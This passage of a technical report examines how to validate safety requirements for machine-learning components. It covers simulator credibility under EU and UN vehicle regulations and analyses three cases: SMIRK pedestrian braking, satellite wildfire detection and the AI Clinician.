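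The 2022 researchers discarded their flaky tests, those whose results varied between runs. This may have removed the most useful ones, because a result is more likely to vary when the car is close to its limit. Keeping flaky tests means running each one several times, because a scenario that fails in one run out of ten on average has a 90% chance of passing a single run and a 35% chance of passing all ten of ten runs.

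A surrogate complicates this because its error model is random by design. Engineers can separate the intended randomness from the simulator's own by storing the random seed, the number the program uses to generate its random draws. If two runs with the same seed give different results, something other than the error model caused the difference.

### Learned world models as simulators

Conventional simulators calculate motion from equations engineers have written. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings, usually of real driving, to generate what the sensors would show after each action of the car. It can produce realistic images and traffic without anyone modelling every object by hand, which makes it attractive for testing a trained detector or an end-to-end driving model.

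World models are less suitable for testing a requirement with a surrogate, because engineers have less control over how the simulated car moves. In a conventional simulator, they can set the stopping distance to 60 metres and inspect the code that applies it. In a world model, the stopping distance results from training, so they have to measure it by braking the simulated car many times. A generated sign might also change shape or disappear between frames, and the team could mistake this for a detection error.

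The recordings limit a world model too. If they contain almost no cars running stop signs at speed, the generated traffic may react in ways that look plausible but are wrong. If a team trains its detector and world model on the same recordings, both may fail in situations missing from those recordings. It would be safer to use the world model to suggest scenarios and then run them in a simulator whose physics the team can check.

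### The European credibility assessment, step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles and includes a procedure for assessing the simulators that manufacturers use as evidence. The procedure is for simulators used to validate the finished driving system, but a team validating SR1 could follow the same steps.

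**Intended use.** The manufacturer describes what the simulation is meant to show, its assumptions and how closely it must match reality. The assessment then defines the range of acceptable uses for the simulator. For SR1, the intended use might be to estimate how often the car brakes too late on straight, dry roads at 72 km/h, under a stated error model. A result for a wet bend would fall outside that range.

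The amount of scrutiny a simulation needs depends on the possible harm to people and on how much the simulated results influence the driving system. If a team relied on simulation alone to support G2.3, the claim in AMLAS that the ML safety requirements are valid, the simulation would need a full assessment on both grounds.

**Checks on the code.** Engineers look for programming errors, compare the simulator's results with exact solutions where these exist, and estimate the numerical errors. For example, if misses are independent, the stop-sign simulation should reproduce the hand-calculated rate of 7 failures in a million. At 20 metres per second, a simulator that updates the car's position every tenth of a second moves it 2 metres at a time, so engineers should shorten the time step and check that the car still stops in the same place. They also vary each input to see which affect the result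 most.

The manufacturer may compare individual models, such as the brake model, or the whole simulated system with measurements from physical tests of real vehicles. It chooses what to measure and how close the match must be, and it has to justify that tolerance. The regulation doesn't set any numbers.

The requirement can determine how much simulation error is tolerable. If the limit is 10 failures in a million, the stop-sign car has no margin, because any stopping distance above 50 metres leaves it with one fewer useful frame and raises the failure rate from 7 to 18 in a million. A simulator that predicts stopping distances to within 5% could not determine whether this car meets the limit.

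The error model needs a different comparison. The regulation gives models of the environment, the sensors and the vehicle as examples of what to validate, but it doesn't mention error models. Its performance requirements don't refer to AI components either, as Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from the French research project PRISSMA. The manufacturer must therefore decide how to include them.

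One way to check a simulator is to record an existing detector's output during a drive on a test track and feed the same detections into the simulator. If the simulated car brakes where the real one did, the simulator reproduces the car's response to the errors in those detections. The team then has to justify only its choice of error model, which requires evidence of how long real detectors' misses last.

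Under the regulation, the validation scenarios should also be sufficient to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios. No finite set of tests can guarantee this. A simulator that matches track tests at 30, 50 and 70 km/h will probably also be accurate at 60 km/h, but there is much less reason to trust it on ice.

The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, calculates its effect on the results, and adds a safety margin where necessary. Accounting for uncertainty can change whether a car meets its safety limit. Suppose the limit is 10 failures in a million, and the car's stopping distance is equally likely to be 46, 48, 50, 52 or 54 metres. Using only the average distance of 50 metres, the calculation gives 7 failures in a million, which is within the limit. Averaging the failure rates for all five distances gives about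 15, which exceeds it. The rate is higher because the longer distances add more failures than the shorter ones prevent.

The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate structural uncertainty. The error models compared earlier gave between 7 and 50,000 failures in a million for the same detection rate. Uncertainty about the brakes is negligible by comparison, so the team would learn more from studying how misses cluster than from measuring the stopping distance more precisely.

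The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval, trace each result to its version, and be able to repeat any random run exactly. For a surrogate, the stored version should include the error model and its settings. Otherwise, an engineer can't tell later whether the failure rate fell because the requirement improved or because someone made the simulated errors milder.

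The people who validate the simulator and those who use it need suitable training and experience. A user who doesn't know that the brakes were validated only on dry roads could easily apply the results to wet ones. The manufacturer's own quality management is the basis for judging competence, and the wording doesn't make clear whether an authority may judge it differently.

The manufacturer collects all of this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

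### A comparison with medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration published guidance in 2023 on the credibility of computational models in medical device submissions. Under this guidance, the manufacturer starts with the question the model is meant to help answer, then rates the model's risk based on its influence on the decision and the harm a wrong decision could cause. A higher risk requires stronger evidence that the model is credible.

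The EU regulation uses much the same two factors to decide which models need a full assessment. The medical approach also relates them to the strength of the evidence. Suppose engineers use simulated patients to choose the alarm limit of an infusion pump. If laboratory tests and clinical data support the same limit, a rough patient model may be enough. If the simulation is the only evidence, the same model needs much more support. The stop-sign team could apply this reasoning to its error model, which largely determines whether SR1 appears adequate.

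The guidance covers models based on physical or other scientific principles and does not apply to stand-alone machine-learning models. A learned world model would therefore be outside its scope.

### The United Nations rules

The EU procedure is part of a wider approach developed at the United Nations, which combines simulation, track tests, public-road tests, audits and monitoring after release. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) turned this approach into the first global rules for fully automated driving.

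The forum adopted the same technical rules under two international agreements because the United States, Canada and China are not parties to the older one. The first version is a UN Regulation under the 1958 agreement, numbered 185 in the final text listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. The second is a Global Technical Regulation under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the forum established the Global Technical Regulation by consensus on 24 June 2026, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining.

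AFP reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, published in The Korea Herald, that an official of the responsible working party expected the adopted rules to enter into force later, in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead reported that this would take about a month, but AFP attributes its date to a named official.

Under the new rules, manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulators, meet credibility criteria. In the January 2026 draft, this requirement also covered track and public-road tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That makes sense because physical tests can be unrepresentative too. For example, a track with new, clean signs provides little evidence about faded ones. The working party was due to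 consider guidance on interpreting the rules in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The EU's own credibility procedure has not changed, although *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 regulation in March, mainly to prepare for unlimited numbers of automated parking systems. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU.

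### When one team writes everything

A simulation can pass all of these checks and still repeat a mistake in the requirement. Suppose the same team writes SR1, selects the scenarios and programs the surrogate. The team assumes that misses are independent, both when it calculates that a 95% detection rate is sufficient and when it builds the error model. The simulation then gives 7 failures in a million, as the team calculated. This agreement is not evidence that misses are independent, even if the code is correct and the simulated brakes match the track tests.

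Scenarios from outside the team are a partial remedy, since they might include the bend that the team forgot. But the team still chooses from the outside database and sets the parameter ranges, so Op den Camp and de Gelder want evidence that the tools for selecting and converting scenarios are valid. And if every scenario uses the same error model, none of them will reveal that misses cluster. A second simulator with the same surrogate has the same limitation.

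A more direct test is to give an outsider only the text of SR1 and ask for the most harmful surrogate that meets it. Someone who doesn't know that misses are supposed to be independent might well submit a detector that misses every third frame at some signs. The team would then have to change the wording of SR1 or defend an assumption it hadn't noticed.

Physical spot checks can reveal mistakes that outsiders share with the team. The checks are more convincing if outsiders choose the signs and the team records its predictions in advance, so that it can't adjust the simulator to fit the results.

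Counting failures on the road is slow unless the mistake is severe. If a detector misses 1 sign in 20 throughout the approach, 60 approaches to different signs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If misses come in runs of five frames on average, the car brakes too late for only 5,800 signs in a million, and reaching the same chance would take about 500 approaches.

The pattern of misses is visible much sooner. A detector with a 95% detection rate misses the sign in about 120 of the 2,400 frames from sixty approaches. About 6 of these misses will directly follow another miss if misses are independent, but about 94 will if they come in runs of five on average. A team could discover that its error model is wrong even if the car stops at every sign. It can make this comparison with an existing detector before training its own, although its own detector may have a different pattern.

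Some shared mistakes will show up only after release. The 2022 EU regulation requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences without delay and to show each year that the system's performance on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. To check the assumptions behind SR1, they would need to record the detector's misses as well as crashes, because a car can still stop in time after its detector has missed many frames in a row.

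## What standards ask for and what published cases found

Most safety standards let the developer choose whether to use expert review, simulation or both. Requiring both could guard against a review or simulation that repeats a mistake made by the people who wrote the requirement.

### What the standards ask for

AMLAS names review and simulation as common approaches without recommending one over the other. Paterson and colleagues require two written justifications. In J2.2, the team explains why its validation approach is sufficient. In J2.1, it explains how it translated real-world concepts into terms that suit a model, such as road distances into regions of pixels, which would be difficult if it had copied its threshold from another project.

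Aviation guidance is more specific. ARP4754B, which SAE International published in December 2023, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. It ties the validation methods to a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Under the previous edition, ARP4754A, validation at levels A and B needs an engineering review as well as analysis, modelling or testing, while one method can be enough at level C. Simulation is a form of modelling, so a team working at level A or B could combine it with the review, but could also choose a calculation instead. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been preparing a companion document for trained models, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

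ISO 21448, which became a full standard for road vehicles in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a camera can't make out a pedestrian in low sun. In the process that Borg and colleagues summarise, engineers verify the system in known hazardous scenarios, then validate it by looking for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they modify the function and update its requirements. Because "validation" here means testing a system, the team may discover a bad ML safety requirement only after building something that meets it.

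ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) specifically covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for developers to derive safety requirements for the AI system and to argue that they are adequate. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) lists what the safety case for an autonomous product must address. Neither prescribes review or simulation for validating a threshold, so a developer could follow either document and still justify a detection rate with only a plausible paragraph, unless an assessor objected.

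### SMIRK's system tests

Borg and colleagues took the 93% accuracy requirement for SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, from an example in AMLAS. They report validating it empirically for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and then in the system tests. SMIRK starts looking for a pedestrian at a time to collision of 4 seconds. This figure was also inherited, and they checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds.

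For the system tests, the team divided six features of a scenario, such as the pedestrian's speed and direction, into a few classes each. From the 2,430 possible combinations, the team chose 25 that together included every pair of classes. It added 13 scenarios in which a cube, cone or other basic shape crossed the road instead of a pedestrian, then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in their numerical values.

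SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios, in the first frame where the time to collision was below 4 seconds. It never braked for a basic shape. However, the car hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. Both counted as passes because the system safety requirement is to start emergency braking when a collision is imminent, which doesn't always prevent the collision.

In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. Braking as hard as in the first collision would have reduced the impact speed to about 11 metres per second. Since the detector had found the pedestrian at once, something else must have delayed or weakened the braking, so a stricter detection requirement would not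 have helped.

The tests did not validate the 93% figure, because they used the trained model, which scored 94.4% on the verification data, and never a detector that only just met the requirement. Even such a detector could have produced the same result by luck. If it missed 7% of frames independently, it would have about a one-in-six chance of finding the pedestrian in the first frame of all 25 scenarios.

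The meaning of the 93% limit also depends on which images are counted. Borg and colleagues divided the number of correct detections by the number of all test images within 80 metres, including 5,880 that contained no pedestrian. By this measure, even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%, and SMIRK's 94.4% means it found 98.0% of the pedestrians. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 3.4% of them. If another tester counted only images with a pedestrian, a detector at the same limit would miss 7%, about twice as many. For children, the team counted only images with a pedestrian, so its figure of 99.4% isn't comparable with the overall score.

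### What the safety cage did to SMIRK's misses

SMIRK's safety cage, which checks for images unlike the training data, reduced false positives from 330 to 23 within 80 metres. This brought the false-positive rate below the required limit, but the cage also increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

Across all distances, 92% of the additional misses involved the same simulated figure, a construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers, so the safety cage probably rejected him because he looked unusual. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single mistake can make it ignore the worker for the rest of the approach. An average detection rate hides this kind of clustering. The system tests did not reveal the problem either, because the worker appeared in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios and SMIRK braked for him each time.

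SMIRK's requirement against clustered misses allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the verification report accepts up to 3%. With the safety cage, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss, so SMIRK passed the team's test but did not meet the requirement as written. Without the safety cage, the detector's rate was 0.13%, which is within both limits.

The requirement on false positives is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. But it also counts detections of real pedestrians as false if the detected box overlaps the true box too little. About half of the 330 false positives were detections of children, for whom braking would have been right. Without them, the rate would have been about 0.10%, almost exactly the limit, rather than 0.21%.

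The team could have tested the requirements themselves by replacing the detector with a surrogate, for example one that never detects one pedestrian in 100 but detects all the others in every frame. This surrogate would satisfy both the 93% and the sequence requirement, but the car would never brake for the missed pedestrian. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on the driver. The hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, but the simulation did not include a driver, so it could not test this assumption.

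### Where the wildfire limits came from

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a planned group of eight small satellites. A neural network on board marks the burning areas in each image, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground. The case study covers Oregon. The team identified two hazards: emergency services miss a fire, or they go to one that doesn't exist.

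Both main limits on the new model are based on the performance of FIRMS, NASA's existing fire-alert service. FIRMS misses 5% of fires, so the model must find at least 95%. In an average month, FIRMS reports about 5,000 fires in the United States, of which about 52 are false alarms, so the model may raise at most 52 false alarms a month. The University of York's *Defining understanding requirements* justifies these limits on the grounds that "equivalent or better performance is safe".

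This reasoning holds only if the false-alarm figures for the United States and Oregon are comparable. The system safety requirement limits false alarms in the area of interest to the rate of the current service. Oregon makes up less than 3% of the area of the United States, so an equal rate per square kilometre would be one or two false alarms a month. The limit for the new system is about forty times that. Fires are unevenly distributed, so the right figure for Oregon may be higher than two, but the national total is a poor substitute for it. Hawkins and colleagues state that they treat the US figures as indicative for Oregon. A reviewer from the state's fire service could have challenged that without running any software.

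The 95% also applies only to fires intense enough to meet an established detection threshold. The robustness conditions exclude fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres, although a new fire is likely to be small. They also exclude night, but another system safety requirement is to inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. The satellites can't meet that requirement for a fire that starts at nine in the evening.

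A reviewer can find some gaps in the requirements only by combining figures from different pages. The model processes one image every five seconds. In that time the satellite passes over 35.7 kilometres of ground, but each image covers at most 32.5 kilometres. If the camera takes pictures at the same rate, it misses at least 3 kilometres in every 36. A fire there wouldn't count as a missed detection, because the 95% figure applies only to fires the instrument has captured.

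The position requirement shows how one component can use up almost all of a system's permitted error. The service must place a fire within 200 metres of its true location. The model's output may extend up to 6 pixels beyond the fire, which Hawkins and colleagues convert to 180 metres. This leaves 20 metres for every other source of error, a distance the satellite travels in about 3 milliseconds. The University of York's guidance avoids the problem by assuming that the images match the expected ground location. The size and coverage of the satellite's images suggest that its pixels are smaller than the 30 metres used in this conversion. If so, 6 pixels cover less than 180 metres, and the margin is larger than 20 metres.

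### What the wildfire tests showed

For the wildfire model, Hawkins and colleagues support G2.3, the claim that the ML safety requirements are valid, with a written rationale for each requirement instead of validation results. These rationales are useful because others can check them, as the Oregon example shows, but they are the team's own explanations, not an independent check.

The later tests used the trained model and verification images that a separate team had collected from places such as New Zealand, North Dakota and Tokyo. The model produced many false detections in every urban image, and Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should rule out its use in urban areas. This result was valuable for showing the model's weaknesses, but it provided no evidence about whether 95% or 52 was the right number.

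They then ran the model on satellite images of Oregon in a simulation that included real hardware. FIRMS couldn't serve as a reference because its satellites had passed over at a different time. The testers therefore judged by eye which pixels showed fire, mainly by how bright a blue they were, in three ways ranging from generous to critical.

| Way of judging | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
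| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model met the limit of 52 false alarms per month under the generous and moderate approaches and narrowly missed it under the critical one. But the counts appear to come from a single pass over the state. At 27 false alarms per pass, the second pass of the month would bring the total to 54, which exceeds the limit. The testers also counted separate detections, while the requirement limits the number of images wrongly reported as containing a fire, and one image may contain several detections.

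An earlier test on 1,000 small image tiles found no false positives. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports an upper bound of 3 per 1,000 tiles. A full image contains about 1,400 tiles, so the result is compatible with up to four false alarms per image, or 52 in about a minute. Calculating the necessary number of test tiles from the monthly limit would have shown, before training began, that 1,000 were too few.

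### Unsafe treatment and the AI Clinician

The team drew on clinicians' opinions and published research to define unsafe treatment for the AI Clinician, the sepsis system. It identified four clinical hazards and described four scenarios in which a treatment decision would be unsafe. When the team applied these definitions to records of past patients, the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than human clinicians in three of the scenarios.

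The team then retrained the model with penalties for recommendations that the experts had defined as unsafe. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, the new version made fewer unsafe recommendations than either the clinicians or the original AI, while expected patient survival remained high. However, the team used safety constraints both to train the model and to judge it, so the improvement shows that the model learned to avoid what the experts had described. If they had left out a dangerous combination of doses, neither the penalties nor the count of unsafe recommendations would have included it.

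The next step was to find out what clinicians do with an unsafe recommendation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a data chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors, who wore eye-tracking glasses, prescribed two drugs, saw the AI's safe or unsafe recommendation on a display and could then change their prescription. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (2023), a preprint about an experiment of this kind, reports 38 participants.

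In the 2025 study, 92% of doctors rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones. Doctors also looked at the unsafe recommendations more often. Because the study deliberately presented unsafe recommendations, the display worked much like a surrogate component. The experiment therefore provides an estimate of how well the rest of the system copes with errors, which the SMIRK and wildfire tests do not.

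A team could use such an estimate to derive a requirement. Suppose a hospital accepts at most 1 unsafe treatment per 1,000 recommendations, and doctors follow 8% of unsafe recommendations. Up to 1.25% of the model's recommendations could then be unsafe. But if doctors on a busy night shift followed half of the unsafe recommendations, the same model would cause about 6 unsafe treatments per 1,000 recommendations. Doctors who wear eye-tracking glasses and know someone is watching are probably more careful than usual.

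Doctors would also see unsafe advice much less often in practice than in the simulation. If 1.25% of recommendations were unsafe and rejection rates stayed the same, doctors would reject about 298 of every 1,000 recommendations, and only about 12 of those would be unsafe. Rejecting advice would seem unnecessary almost every time, which could gradually make doctors less critical of it, an effect that a single session in a simulated ward can't measure.

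The results also depend on which errors are chosen. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a related experiment with six patient cases designed by three doctors on the research team. Other doctors tried out the cases beforehand and agreed with 93% of the safe or unsafe ratings. This agreement makes the ratings credible, but it also means that most of the unsafe recommendations were easy to recognise, and doctors would probably catch fewer borderline ones.

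### The cases compared

| | SMIRK | Wildfire detection | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirement | An example in AMLAS | The performance of an existing service | Clinicians' opinions and published research |
| Scrutiny by people | Formal inspection by automotive specialists | Written rationale by the authors | Joint work by clinicians and safety engineers |
| What the simulation tested | The trained model in a simulated car | The trained model on real satellite images | Doctors' responses to safe and unsafe advice |
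| What scrutiny by people changed | Added two robustness requirements | No change reported | Defined unsafe treatment, which led to retraining |
| What testing showed | The model passed, despite two collisions | Unsuitable for urban areas; false alarms depend on the judge | Most doctors reject unsafe advice |
| Was the numerical limit itself tested? | No | No | No limit to test, but the results could help to set one |

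The SMIRK and wildfire teams both tested a trained model, so they left the requirement itself untested.

None of the three teams gave the same requirements to reviewers and to a simulation team and compared the results, so the cases don't show which method finds more faults. A fair experiment would involve inserting known faults into a sound specification and giving several teams equal time, each with one of the two methods. The result would depend largely on the mix of faults. Review would probably find more if there were ten missing conditions and one badly chosen threshold, and simulation if the proportions were reversed.

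The next table therefore compares the methods fault by fault. The last column gives the kind of evidence for each row, often only a calculation or a single case.

| Fault in the requirement | Expert review | Simulation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or calculation | Can find it if someone repeats the calculation | Finds it only if the error makes the system fail | Calculation: lane-centring car |
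| Missing condition | Can find it | Finds it only if a scenario includes the condition | Case: SMIRK's inspection |
| Term with several meanings | Can find it, but readers may all assume the same meaning | Reveals it when someone programs the surrogate | Case: SMIRK's 93% |
| Threshold copied from elsewhere | Can find it if the source is stated | Can find it if the surrogate performs at the limit | Case: wildfire false alarms |
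| Errors that cluster | Can explain the cause, but not estimate the rate | Can find it if the error model includes clusters | Calculation: stop-sign detector |
| Threshold too lenient | Unreliable for rare failures | Can find it with a surrogate at the limit | Research on expert risk estimates; calculation |
| Wrong assumption about other components | Can find it if the right specialist takes part | Can find it if the real software is running | Simulations with Apollo |
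| People don't correct errors as expected | Can raise the concern | Can measure it with real staff | Experiment: Festor and colleagues |
| Hazard missing from the system safety requirements | Can find it | Unlikely, because nobody is checking for it | Case: prostate-cancer software |

An entry such as "can find it" does not guarantee that the method will find the problem. SMIRK's inspectors had the accuracy requirement to review, yet the final specification still contained an ambiguous term. A simulation can also miss the problem if its error model or scenarios leave out what makes the requirement unsafe.

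### A working order

For example, a team might combine the two methods to check the limit of 52 false alarms a month. Suppose that four fire crews respond to the alerts and that each false alarm occupies one crew for three hours.

The team starts with a review because it can remove faults that would otherwise waste simulation time. The reviewers notice that the limit comes from national figures. They can't say how many false alarms the crews could handle, so they keep 52 as a provisional figure and pass the question to the simulation team.

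The simulation team programs a surrogate that sends exactly 52 false alarms a month to a simulated control room. If the alarms arrive at regular intervals, one every 14 hours, no more than one crew is ever away, so the limit looks generous.

Next, the reviewers examine the simulation's assumptions, which should be stated in plain words, such as "false alarms arrive at regular intervals", because few firefighters would spot a faulty assumption in the code. The group should include people who did not help build the simulation. A satellite engineer would probably object that a satellite crosses the state in about a minute. If the model mistakes a common type of roof for fire, the strip of land photographed in that minute could set off many alarms. The integration test supports the objection, with 27 false alarms in one pass on the moderate reading. The team changes the error model to match and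 runs the simulation again. Four crews now need about 20 hours to check the 27 alarms, and a real fire during that time may have to wait.

The team then revises the requirement, for example to allow no more than two false alarms in any three hours, so that at least two crews are always free. Testers can check this limit on complete passes, and it rules out the dangerous pattern however likely that pattern is.

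The revised requirement needs another review because a change that closes one gap can open another. Two false alarms every three hours add up to more than 480 a month. Crews would remain available, but operators might start ignoring the alerts, a danger that Hawkins and colleagues also identify. The team therefore also needs a monthly limit, and an experiment with real operators could help set it, much as the simulated ward did for doctors.

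This process can stop once the simulated system meets its safety requirement under every pattern of errors that the wording allows. The team should exclude a pattern as unrealistic only with the reviewers' approval, and the reviewers should reopen the question whenever the rest of the system changes. If the fire service in this example lost a crew, two false alarms would leave only one crew free, even though the model and its requirements had not changed.
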